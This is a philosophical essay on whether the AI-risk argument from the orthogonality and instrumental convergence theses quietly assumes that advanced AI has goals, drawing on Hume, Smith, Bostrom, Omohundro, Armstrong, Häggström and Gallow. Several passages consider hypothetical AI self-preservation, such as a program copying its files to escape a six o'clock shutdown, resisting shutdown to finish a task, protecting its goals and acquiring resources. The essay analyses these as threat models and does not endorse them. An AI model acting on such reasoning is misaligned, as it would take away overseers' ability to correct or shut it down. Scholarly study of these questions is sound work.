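# The belief-desire model of agents and the source of goal pursuit in the argument for AI risk

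## Beliefs, desires and the two claims about advanced AI

The belief-desire model holds that an action comes from a desire for some outcome together with a belief about how to bring it about. The philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for the model in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and many philosophers still accept some version of it. The model also underlies a well-known argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. Its proponents treat intelligence as skill at forming beliefs and making plans, treat goals as something separate, and then work out what a very intelligent system would do in pursuit of almost any goal. Their argument works only if the system has a goal, and one can ask whether they have argued that it would have one or just assumed so by picturing a mind as a set of beliefs plus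 a set of desires.

Imagine a program that runs on a company's servers and has two accurate beliefs, where a belief is a state that represents how the world is and should change to fit the world. The program believes that an engineer will shut it down at six o'clock and that copying its files to a second machine would keep it running. These beliefs alone do not determine whether it will copy the files. It could hold both, print them when someone asks, and stop at six. Now suppose it also has the goal of finishing a calculation by the next morning. The shutdown would interfere with that goal, and copying the files would be a means to achieve it. Bostrom (2012) argues more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it still exists, and so has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on its own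 survival. Without a goal, the program would not have gained this reason by learning more facts about servers and engineers.

### Hume and Smith on what moves an agent

Hume argued that reason never moves the will by itself and so cannot oppose passion. In his words, reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He was rejecting the old and respectable idea that reason and passion compete for control of the will and that reason ought to win. Some reasoning concerns abstract relations, as arithmetic does, and a merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Other reasoning concerns causes and effects. It shows us what leads to what, but if we are indifferent to both the cause and the effect, Hume wrote, the connection between them cannot concern us. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning directs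 it.

Hume also argued that reason cannot contradict a passion such as anger or thirst, because a passion is not a copy of anything. A belief can be false because it is a kind of copy, which may not match the original. A passion can rest on a mistaken belief, and then it ends when the person discovers the mistake. If I want a fruit for its taste and you convince me that it tastes foul, I stop wanting it. But a passion that involves no such mistake is not contrary to reason, even if it is a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger.

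Philosophers now describe Hume's contrast as a difference in "direction of fit". Suppose a woman believes she has food in the cupboard for tomorrow, and also wants to have food for tomorrow. When she opens the cupboard and sees bare shelves, she stops believing she has the food but still wants it, so she goes to the shop. Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) bases its account on this difference: a belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to persist and dispose its holder to change things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), which traces the idea to Elizabeth Anscombe, likens beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to commands. It adds that philosophers still disagree about what the comparison literally means.

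Desire in this sense need not involve any feeling. Hume already allowed for calm desires, "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". Smith goes further. According to Holton's (2009) teaching notes, *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith treats a desire as a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. This makes the model easy to apply to machines, because we don't first have to decide whether a machine feels anything. Jebari and Lundborg apply it in this way in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, and they repeat a popular metaphor in which beliefs are a map and desires are the destinations. A more detailed map makes a destination easier to reach, but no amount of detail supplies the destination.

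One reason to think that a belief alone cannot move a person is that many beliefs plainly do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes that an antibiotic will cure a certain infection. She may take the drug if she thinks she has the infection and wants to be cured, or judges that she ought to treat it, but the belief about the antibiotic does not motivate her by itself. Smith offers a more general argument. Having a reason that actually motivates you involves, among other things, having a goal. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit, and a state with that direction of fit is a desire. So wherever there is a motivating reason, there is a desire. This argument starts with someone who already has a goal, rather than someone who merely has beliefs, and concludes that this person has a desire.

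Some critics of the argument think that a single state, a "besire", could have both directions of fit, and that moral judgments are states of this kind. Smith calls such a state incoherent. Holton replies that the two directions concern different contents, since the belief that racism is wrong comes with a desire that there be less racism, not a desire that racism stop being wrong. If Holton is right, Smith can still argue only from simplicity, that we can explain action without besires and so should not add them. The Humean view is still dominant, according to the encyclopedia, but it has serious opponents, including Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon, who hold that a moral belief can itself give rise to motivation.

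### Three claims that share a name

Philosophers use "Humean" for several claims at once. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) separates three of them, and the case of the program at six o'clock shows why separating them matters.

One claim is that action requires a desire. Holton points out that this is stronger than the tradition's original idea that beliefs alone are not enough for action. What is needed besides beliefs might be something other than a desire. Intentions are a candidate, since we control them in a way that we do not control our desires.

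Another claim is that beliefs do not by themselves produce desires. In Sinhababu's version, reasoning can change what you desire only if some desire was among its starting points. Nobody disputes this for instrumental goals, which people pursue as a means to something else. A person who wants to be well, and learns that an antibiotic would make her well, comes to want the antibiotic because of a goal she already had. The dispute is about final goals, which people pursue for their own sake. Smith insists that action needs a desire, but he thinks reasoning can create new final goals. On his view, someone who comes to believe that she would want a thing if she were fully rational may come to want it for that reason. Hume's own position is less clear than that of his followers. He says that when we expect pain from an object we feel an aversion to it, which looks rather like a belief giving rise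 to a passion, unless a standing dislike of pain already lies behind it.

The remaining claim is that belief and desire are, in Hume's phrase, "distinct existences", so any desire could in principle be combined with any set of beliefs. Two people can agree about every fact and act differently because they want different things. This claim is about which combinations are possible, and it leaves open whether certain beliefs and desires usually occur together, or even whether one causes the other. Fire causes smoke, for example, though the two are distinct. Smith can therefore accept that beliefs and desires are distinct and still hold that some beliefs cause desires.

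None of this implies that a thing with beliefs must have desires. If action requires a desire, then anything that acts has one, but a thing that only represents the world need not. If beliefs do not produce desires, then a system that began with only beliefs could reason indefinitely and still want nothing, which makes it harder to explain how it would come to have a goal. Sinhababu takes the distinctness of the two states to mean that the presence of a belief does not entail the presence of a desire. Some philosophers hold that we can credit a thing with beliefs only if we also credit it with desires, but that is a separate view and needs its own defence.

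Supporters of the Humean theory disagree about how widely it applies. Some regard it as a conceptual truth about every possible agent. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, defends it only as a truth about the actions that human beings perform or are psychologically able to perform. His evidence comes from human experience: we take pleasure in thinking about what we want, our attention drifts towards it, and a vivid image of it strengthens our desire for it. This may be good evidence about people, but it does not directly support a claim about how a computer program must work.

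### When to credit something with a desire

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel showed that "desire" can express two different ideas. He wanted to allow that another person's suffering gives me a reason to help, whatever I happen to want, but this conflicted with the Humean theory. He granted the theory, then examined how much that committed him to. Suppose that the likelihood of future happiness moves me to do something now. It is then appropriate to say that I desire my future happiness, but we say so because I was moved. The desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of my being moved, which leaves open whether it helped to cause anything.

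Philippa Foot took up the point with a case like that of the woman at the cupboard. A man goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. He does want to avoid hunger, but in Foot's view "want" here indicates only the direction in which he is moving.

In the weak sense, a desire is any disposition we credit to a system simply because it does something. Economists use a similar notion when they infer people's preferences from their choices. Holton warns that in this sense it is trivially true that every action has a desire behind it, because anything that gets an agent to act counts as a desire. This can have silly results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, the simplest dispositional theory implies that a woman who tends to stutter has a desire to stutter.

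*A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden's polemic against the passage just described, uses a more demanding notion of desire. Pigden takes a desire for some outcome to be the ground of a complicated disposition. Someone who has the desire will act differently as their beliefs about how to reach the outcome change, and will want to remove whatever stands in the way. Even a desire to whistle while working is more than a tendency to whistle, because a person who really wants to whistle will take out their chewing gum first. A desire in this strong sense is a lasting state aimed at an outcome, and it combines with new beliefs to produce new means to that outcome in many situations.

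The man on his way to the shop very probably has a goal that he would pursue by other means. If the shop were shut, he would try another or borrow some eggs from a neighbour. But we learn this from what he does when circumstances change, or from what we know of people in general, and not from the single trip. An example from Dennis Stampe, which the encyclopedia also reports, shows more clearly the gap between taking a means and having the goal. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and this belief causes him to serve that way. In a sense he takes the means to double-faulting, but he does not want to double-fault, and if he learned of other ways to do it, he would not use them.

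Pigden thinks Nagel's argument fails, and his main criticism is persuasive. If John is a son, it follows logically that he had parents, but no one infers that his parents played no part in producing him. Likewise, a desire that follows logically from a description of an action may still have caused the action. Nagel's argument still supports a caution about evidence, and Pigden comes close to granting it. He accepts that a person could conceivably act on a belief about how to reach some outcome without being disposed to reach it any other way, though he says this would be "psychologically weird" in a human being.

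Jebari and Lundborg discuss a thermostat that switches on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a certain reading. They credit it with a belief and a desire because they think we can attribute these to anything when doing so helps us predict what it will do. At most, they say, the thermostat desires to start the air conditioning at a certain reading, and that desire is too specific to give rise to any other. A desire for a comfortable room would not fit its behavior, because it will cool a room that is already cool enough if the sun falls directly on the thermometer, and it will never close the blinds on a hot afternoon. The thermostat has a desire in the weak sense, which means we attribute the desire because of what the thermostat does. Having this desire would not lead it to stop someone from unplugging it.

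The two senses differ by degrees, and some systems' behaviour will vary with circumstances much more than a thermostat's and much less than a shopper's. The strong sense is the one that matters for the program at six o'clock, because copying files to another machine is a new means to an end the program already had, and it found that means through a new belief. A disposition to carry out calculations whenever someone submits them would not be enough to produce this behaviour.

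### The two theses

The argument about AI rests on two claims in Bostrom's paper. He uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, so a brilliant planner might care only about something trivial, such as counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources, because these are useful for almost any goal.

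These theses support a forecast about a particular machine only if we also assume that the machine will have at least one desire in the strong sense, in addition to its beliefs and its skill at planning. We can call this the pairing assumption. A desire in the weak sense is not enough, since a thermostat has one and is still easy to unplug.

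## Bostrom's 2012 argument: where the goals come in

Every machine Bostrom discusses in *The Superintelligent Will* has a goal from the start, so he does not argue for the pairing assumption. He asks us to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, whose points represent "intelligent agents of different paired specifications". One point might represent a mediocre planner that wants to make paperclips, and another a brilliant planner that wants to calculate the decimals of pi forever.

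At six o'clock, before we gave it a calculation to finish, the program had no place on this graph. Its beliefs were accurate, and we can imagine it as good as we like at working out what would follow from any action, so it had a position on the intelligence axis. But the other axis is a list of goals, and the program had none, so it had no position there, not even at zero. Bostrom does not say that such a program is impossible. His graph leaves it out because it is a graph of agents, and every agent on it has a goal.

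Bostrom mentions some limits on which goals can go with which levels of intelligence. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for complicated motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. But these limits have no bearing on whether a system has a goal at all.

The convergence thesis also assumes that the agent already has a final goal. Bostrom calls a means convergent if it would make "the agent's goal" easier to achieve across many different final goals and situations. An agent without a final goal would not have this reason to pursue such means. Besides survival and resources, Bostrom's examples include better technology, greater intelligence and "goal-content integrity", which means keeping one's present final goals. An agent has a reason to keep its final goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it is still pursuing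 them later.

### The argument in steps

The two theses, and the forecast people draw from them, are as follows. "Superintelligent" here means far more intelligent than any human.

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.
2. More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. So a machine's high intelligence does not guarantee that its final goals will be good for people.
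4. For a wide range of final goals, and in a wide range of situations, survival and resources make success more likely.
5. An intelligent agent with one of these goals will probably recognise this and seek survival and resources (with step 4, the instrumental convergence thesis).
6. A future superintelligent machine will have at least one final goal, in the form of a desire in the strong sense (the pairing assumption).
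7. So that machine will probably seek survival and resources, and may harm people in the process.

If engineers only ever built superintelligent machines that answer questions and want nothing, the forecast would be false. The first five steps could still all be true, since they concern what is possible and what agents with goals tend to do. The argument therefore depends on the pairing assumption. Strictly, it also depends on the machine having a goal that survival and resources would help it achieve. Bostrom's argument about survival, for example, applies only to goals that extend some way into the future.

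The orthogonality thesis is that for each level of intelligence and each goal, there could be an agent with both. It does not follow that every intelligent machine has some goal, so the thesis does not establish the pairing assumption. Similarly, a house of any size can be painted any colour, but many houses are left as bare brick.

Supporters of the thesis acknowledge that it claims little. Bostrom notes that it concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent machine a particular goal may be hard in practice even if we know how to build "the intelligence part". The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the online reference article *Orthogonality Thesis*, explains it as a claim of the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that", made about the whole range of possible designs. It need not hold for every design or every way of building an agent, and it leaves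 open whether any researcher would want to build an AI that makes paperclips. Such a modest claim is easy to defend, but it does not imply that the next machine someone builds will want anything.

### Whether Hume supplies the goal

Bostrom uses Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action to address one objection to the orthogonality thesis. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to hold certain beliefs, perhaps about what is morally good, that would necessarily motivate it. This objection fails if Hume was right, but Bostrom says that the thesis does not presuppose Hume's view, and he gives three ways it could be true even if Hume was wrong.

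Bostrom suggests three ways the orthogonality thesis could hold even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves. First, sufficiently strong standing desires could outweigh anything that beliefs motivate, so we could get an agent of any intelligence to pursue any course of action. Second, a machine could be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that supposedly motivate. It might be superb at engineering, for example, and have no views about what is good. Third, and more radically, perhaps someone could build a highly intelligent system, or "optimization process", so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. The thesis would still hold if its builders could make it "motivated to pursue any given final goal".

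This last suggestion removes the belief-desire psychology but keeps the goal. If the alien system pursues its goal in many situations, by whatever means it discovers, then something in it functions as a desire in the strong sense, even if we call it something else, and the convergence thesis will apply to it too. This is good evidence that Hume's model does not supply the goal in Bostrom's paper. The goal is there because Bostrom chose to write about agents.

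Hume's model makes the pairing assumption harder to defend. If some beliefs did motivate by themselves, contrary to Hume, a machine might acquire a goal just by learning enough about the world. That would give us a reason to expect very intelligent machines to have goals, but also an objection to the orthogonality thesis, since these goals would depend on what the machine had learned and could not be just anything. Anyone who uses Hume's model to answer that objection gives up this source of goals and has to find another.

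Bostrom mentions two possible sources of a superintelligent machine's goals when he discusses how we might predict what it will do. Its designers may succeed in giving it a goal, and we can then predict that it will pursue that goal. Or someone may make a digital copy of a human brain, and the copy may inherit that person's motivations. Either would make the pairing assumption true of that machine. But Bostrom offers them as ways to work out which goals a machine has, and he does not argue that people will build all advanced machines in one of these ways.

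### Weak and strong desires in the argument

The goal might also be assumed unnoticed if "desire" changes meaning partway through the argument. An advanced AI will surely do something, and whatever acts has a desire, at least in the weak sense. An agent with a desire has reasons to survive and gather resources, so an advanced AI will have these reasons. But this last step requires a desire in the strong sense, because only that kind gives rise to new means such as resisting shutdown.

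Bostrom uses the strong sense from the beginning, so he does not argue in this way. He says that an agent may not count as having a set of motivations unless they are part of how it makes decisions, which is more than the weak sense requires. His argument about survival also relies on a goal that the agent could promote in many different scenarios.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an earlier version of the argument that seems to cover more machines. He claimed that certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". In a March 2008 talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) defined an intelligent system as one that is "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world", whatever the goal and whether the system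 was a neural network or a theorem prover. So "any design" means any design for pursuing a goal. A machine that made perfect predictions but pursued no goal would not count as intelligent under this definition. We therefore need a separate reason to think that the machines people build will fit it.

The talk also contains an argument that might seem to supply such a reason. Economists represent an agent's preferences by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. Omohundro appeals to a theorem that an agent must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off. Omohundro argues that a machine able to modify itself will try to remove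 such faults, end up behaving as a rational economic agent, and protect its utility function from change.

The theorem guarantees only that the agent behaves *as if* it had a utility function, which is a very weak condition. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so we cannot infer a goal from the existence of the function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs this argument from Rohin Shah and accepts it as technically sound, but says it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates Shah's starting point with a creature that just twitches. A utility function that gives the highest value to exactly those twitches is one the creature maximises perfectly. The creature desires to twitch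 in this weak sense, but it will do nothing to stop you from picking it up.

The threat of exploitation will not turn this creature into a planner. Omohundro counts a system as exploited if it loses resources without a compensating benefit "according to its own values", so only a system that already has values can be exploited. AI Impacts argues against Shah that coherence arguments do create some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, but its statement of what these arguments show begins "Whatever things you care about". Such pressure might well make a muddled set of goals orderly, but it is hard to see how it could give a goal to a system that cared about nothing.

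Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the assumption openly. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis and defines an artificial intelligence as an algorithm that can achieve goals in varied and general situations. A footnote to the definition begins, "We need to assume it has goals, of course." Armstrong admits that it is very tricky to tell whether something is a goal-based agent, and settles for an informal test in which an agent has goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals.

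Armstrong's test is more demanding than the weak sense of desire, because a single trip to the shop would not pass it, but less demanding than the strong sense. A marble passes the test because it ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever on the side you release it, yet it cannot learn of an obstacle and plan a way around it. A goal that makes a machine resist shutdown has to combine with the machine's beliefs, which the test does not mention.

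A distinction he draws later in the paper is closer to what the argument requires. A utility function can be prescriptive, meaning that programmers put it into the machine and the machine uses it to choose actions, or descriptive, meaning that it is an abstract summary of preferences the agent has for other reasons. Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true of machines with a prescriptive function, because we could replace the function with any other. However, he points out that many possible designs, including neural networks, do not work like this, and neither do human beings. The twitching creature has only a descriptive function, so the fact that its behaviour maximises something does not show that it is trying to maximise something.

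### The case for the defence

A defender of the argument can reply that nobody has hidden anything. Bostrom's subtitle refers to "advanced artificial agents", both of his theses are about agents, and he states the convergence thesis for agents that have any of a wide range of final goals. Armstrong states his assumption in a footnote to his definition of AI. Omohundro's (2016) one-sentence summary of his argument, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, begins "If your goal is to play good chess". These are conditional claims, and you can establish a conditional claim without showing that its condition holds, just as a doctor can tell you that a certain infection causes fever without assuming that you have it.

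The defender can add that the argument was aimed at people who already expected a superintelligent machine to have motives, and expected these to be good. Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis because he kept meeting the claim that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. Someone who says this has granted that the machine will be motivated to act, so Armstrong only needs to show that its motives could be bad. Yudkowsky takes the thesis to mean that it is possible to build a nice AI, but also possible to fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord. Bostrom is similarly cautious, warning that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values we associate with wisdom, or that one whose final goal is to calculate pi will leave people alone.

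This defence succeeds for Bostrom's 2012 paper, but it also limits what the paper can show. A forecast about whatever superintelligence people create depends on the condition holding, and some writers make such forecasts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Bostrom concludes from the two theses that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" if people create a superintelligent machine. Omohundro said in his talk that his conclusions held for almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all the systems discussed at the conference. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical blog post, even takes Omohundro's paper to be about AIs of the kind we already have. Other writers handle the condition more carefully. Gallow explicitly grants that the machine has desires before asking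 what follows, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes goal pursuit a separate premise and argues for it.

A more ambitious defence is that the pairing assumption hardly needs an argument, because giving a goal to a very intelligent system would be so easy. Armstrong imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If we could build one, we could connect it to a less intelligent AI that had some goal. The second AI would ask the Oracle what would result from each of its possible actions and choose the one that best served its goal. Together, the two would form a superintelligent system with that goal.

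Yudkowsky's description of a paperclip-making AI makes the extra step look even smaller. He suggests that everything the AI has to work out is a question of fact: how many paperclips a given policy would lead to, and which policy would lead to a large number of them. A machine that prints the answers could do exactly the same reasoning as one that carries out the best policy, and the two would differ only in what they do with the answer.

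This gives us a reason to expect that somebody will build a machine with goals, since people would find one useful and the extra step might be short. But in Armstrong's example, we supply the goal by connecting the Oracle to something that already has one; the Oracle does not acquire it by getting better at answering questions. Armstrong also doesn't think an AI must end up with goals for the world around it. He considers a superintelligent AI whose goals lie entirely within a game we control, and he includes the claim that an AI "will always come to care intrinsically about things in the real world" among the implausible things he says a critic of the orthogonality thesis must believe.

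Armstrong also repeats an online commentator's joke about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. We could equally ask how good it would have to be before it started guarding its power cable. Omohundro can reply that guarding the cable would help it play more chess, while feeding the hungry would not. His reply works if the computer wants to play chess in the strong sense and can find out about the cable, but skill at chess guarantees neither.

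### Müller and Cannon on the meaning of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reconstruct the standard argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction. Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true on a charitable reading, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each, so the conclusion does not follow.

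The premise about control uses "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. The orthogonality thesis uses it to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using a single meaning throughout. If they choose general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, and someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand might come to see that there are better things to do. A machine that surpasses us in every other respect could presumably do the same.

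If they choose instrumental intelligence, the premise about control becomes doubtful. Some game-playing programs are already better than any human at finding the means to win, and they threaten nobody. A chess program has no knowledge of anything beyond the board. The chess computer in Omohundro's story becomes dangerous only because it can consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's psychology. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They think that a machine able to widen its view like the general could also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, and they support this with the example of an imagined, much improved version of the Go program AlphaGo.

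This complaint is separate from the one about the pairing assumption, and you could answer either without answering the other. Even if we all agreed to use "intelligence" for instrumental skill, and enough of it would put a machine beyond our control, we would still not know that the machine wanted anything. If we did know that it had a goal, Müller and Cannon could still ask whether it would keep that goal after thinking about it. Their main objection assumes that the machine has a goal, because a machine cannot revise a goal it does not have.

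They do raise the other issue briefly, when they consider whether a machine might see that its goals are wrong but have no motivation to act differently. "In fact, it may lack motivation altogether", they write. They ask whether superintelligent AI without motivation is possible and whether it would be an existential risk, but they do not try to answer. If it is possible, the pairing assumption does not follow from what intelligence is, and anyone who relies on that assumption must argue for it from how people will build these machines. Such AI might still be dangerous, for instance if people used its answers to make weapons. But this danger would differ from the one in Bostrom's paper, because the machine would have no purpose of its own for which it needed to survive.

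### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replied that the argument needs only one kind of intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve one goal or another. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goals, but thinks it would hardly ever change them. How often it would reflect on them is an open question and may depend on its design.

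His reason is that an AI needs some standard for comparing goals. If an AI with the goal of making paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it can only judge by the number of paperclips that would result, so it will nearly always do better to keep its present goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to smash the paperclip maker and destroy any paperclips it finds, but offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the paperclip maker changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. The paperclip maker would then agree, because the change would result in more paperclips.

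This is a good answer to Müller and Cannon's main objection, provided that the AI judges every option by its final goal, including the option of changing that goal. It does not answer their question about motivation, because Häggström tells us to imagine an AI that already has the goal of making paperclips. His definition of an AI's goal as "what the AI acts towards achieving" does not settle the question either. He points out that the theory of AI has been concerned with how systems operate and function since Turing. If he means only that we can describe the AI's behaviour as tending towards some outcome, then anything that acts has a goal, but that goal may be a desire only in the weak sense. A goal that the AI uses as a standard and protects from revision is a desire in the strong sense. The danger of confusing the two senses is greater in Häggström's reply than in Bostrom's paper.

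An exchange between Häggström and the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors shows how this can happen. Lindenfors asked why the AI could not work out that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal could never have been simply to make paperclips, but must have been to make them until it found a worthier goal and then pursue that one. This resembles Nagel's point about desires that we attribute to people because they acted. If we revise our account of the AI's goal whenever it does something unexpected, we will always find a goal that fits, but we can't use it to predict anything. Häggström later acknowledges that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

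Bostrom also remarks in passing that whether humans have final goals at all is debatable. Humans are the most intelligent animals we know of, so if they might lack final goals, we cannot assume that an intelligent agent must have one.

Häggström thinks the most serious threat to his position comes from ethics. There might be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent might be able to learn them, and knowing them might compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it is true, a superintelligent AI could be expected to give up paperclips for whatever morality requires. Moral knowledge would also give a motive to a machine that started with none, which Bostrom's use of Hume rules out. Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but cannot exclude it, so he gives it a probability between zero and one. The chance that it is true reduces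 the risk from AI without removing it, so the argument's conclusion that there is a risk still holds.

We can treat the pairing assumption in the same way. Let *G* be the claim that a given superintelligent machine has a suitable final goal, and let *C* be the claim that it causes a catastrophe. Then

P(*C*) = P(*C* | *G*) × P(*G*) + P(*C* | not *G*) × P(not *G*).

The orthogonality and convergence theses are reasons to think that P(*C* | *G*), the probability of catastrophe if the machine has such a goal, is not small. They leave P(*G*) open. To estimate P(*G*), we would need to know what kinds of machine people are likely to build and whether the way they build them produces goals.

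## Gallow's imagined superintelligence: what follows once desires are granted

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow in effect studies only *P*(*C* | *G*), the probability that a superintelligent machine will cause a catastrophe if it has a suitable final goal. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks why it must have desires. Perhaps it could play chess, write emails, manage your money and direct air traffic without wanting anything. Most technology that already does jobs for us has desires only in a loose, metaphorical sense. Gallow thinks this is a fair concern about Bostrom's argument, but he sets it aside and grants that Sia has desires.

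Gallow also assumes, for the sake of argument, that Sia's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, though if engineers train a machine for some task, we might expect it to want to do that task. Even with both concessions, he finds little support for Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome.

### Beliefs and desires in numbers

Gallow uses expected utility theory, which is a version of the belief-desire model with numbers. Probabilities play the part of beliefs. A function *D* plays the part of desires. It gives a real number to every "world", meaning every complete way things could turn out, and the number is higher the better that world would satisfy the agent's desires. To evaluate an act *A*, the agent takes each world *W*, multiplies *D*(*W*) by the probability of *W* if it performs *A*, and adds up the results:

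EU(*A*) = Σ *P<sub>A</sub>*(*W*) × *D*(*W*).

A rational agent then chooses an act with the highest expected utility. The probabilities are as distinct from the function *D* as Hume thought beliefs were from desires.

Suppose the program facing shutdown at six o'clock has a long task to finish. The task has a 0.9 probability of getting done if the program stays on and 0.2 if it is shut down, since someone else might pick up the work. The five systems below all have these two beliefs, and each would succeed in staying on if it resisted.

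| What the system wants | Expected utility of resisting | Expected utility of allowing shutdown | Reason to resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To have the long task done | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| To have done another task by five o'clock, which it did | 1 | 1 | No |
| To stop when someone asks it to | 0 | 1 | No |
| Nothing more than anything else (every world has the value 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Nothing at all (it has no function *D*) | Undefined | Undefined | No |

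The agent that wants the long task done assigns a value of 1 to worlds where that happens and 0 to all others. Resisting therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, compared with 0.2 for shutdown. The agent would still resist if doing so had a drawback that lowered its expected utility by less than the difference of 0.7. The agent whose task ended at five gains nothing by resisting, since nothing that happens after six can change whether it met its deadline. The agent that wants to stop when asked has a reason to help the engineer.

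An indifferent agent differs from a system with no desires. The indifferent agent compares the two acts and finds them equally good, so expected utility theory permits either. The theory does not apply to a system without a function *D*, because there is nothing to multiply 0.9 by. Such a system may still do something at six o'clock, and we could then invent a function that fits what it did, as we could for the twitching creature, but that function would represent a desire only in the weak sense.

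### What a random sample of desires leaves out

Sampling from all possible desires does not cover every system in the table. Suppose there are only two worlds, so that a desire function is a pair of numbers, which we can plot as a point on a plane. The indifferent agents are the points where the two numbers are equal, and they form a diagonal line. A line has no area, so a point drawn from a continuous distribution over the plane has zero probability of landing on it. A system without desires has no pair of numbers, so it isn't anywhere on the plane, just as it had no place on Bostrom's graph. No distribution over the plane could give it a positive probability.

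Gallow's distribution has both features. In his appendix, he assumes that each world's value has a continuous distribution and is independent of the others, so the probability that any two worlds have exactly the same value is zero. In one of his proofs, he similarly ignores ties between acts because they have probability zero. He defines the space of desires as the set of all functions from worlds to real numbers, which leaves out any system that has no desires. The space does include the "maximally indifferent" Sia he mentions in passing, but a random draw will almost surely miss it.

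An almost indifferent agent, which only just prefers a finished task to an unfinished one, will resist shutdown as readily as an agent that cares about the task enormously, unless it has some other desire that counts against resisting. If we multiply every value of *D* by a million, every expected utility grows by the same factor, so the agent makes the same choices.

The sample also leaves out the agent whose task ended at five. That agent values worlds equally if they share the same history up to five o'clock, however they differ afterwards. A function that gives an independent random number to every complete history has no chance of doing this, so a randomly sampled Sia will have preferences about the whole future. Gallow has already granted that Sia has desires, so this is not an error on his part. But his probabilities describe agents with randomly chosen desires about everything, so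 we cannot read them as probabilities about the machines people might build.

### Gallow's results

Gallow first shows that we can infer little from the bare fact that an agent has desires. His Proposition 1 is that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one of them and infinitely many favour the other. For example, an agent that wanted the long task to remain undone would welcome the shutdown. To prove the proposition, Gallow notes that if the consequences differ, some set of worlds is more likely under act *A* than under act *B*. If an agent assigns one utility to every world in that set and a lower utility to every other world, *A* has the higher expected utility. There are infinitely many such pairs of utilities, and the same argument works with *A* and *B* exchanged.

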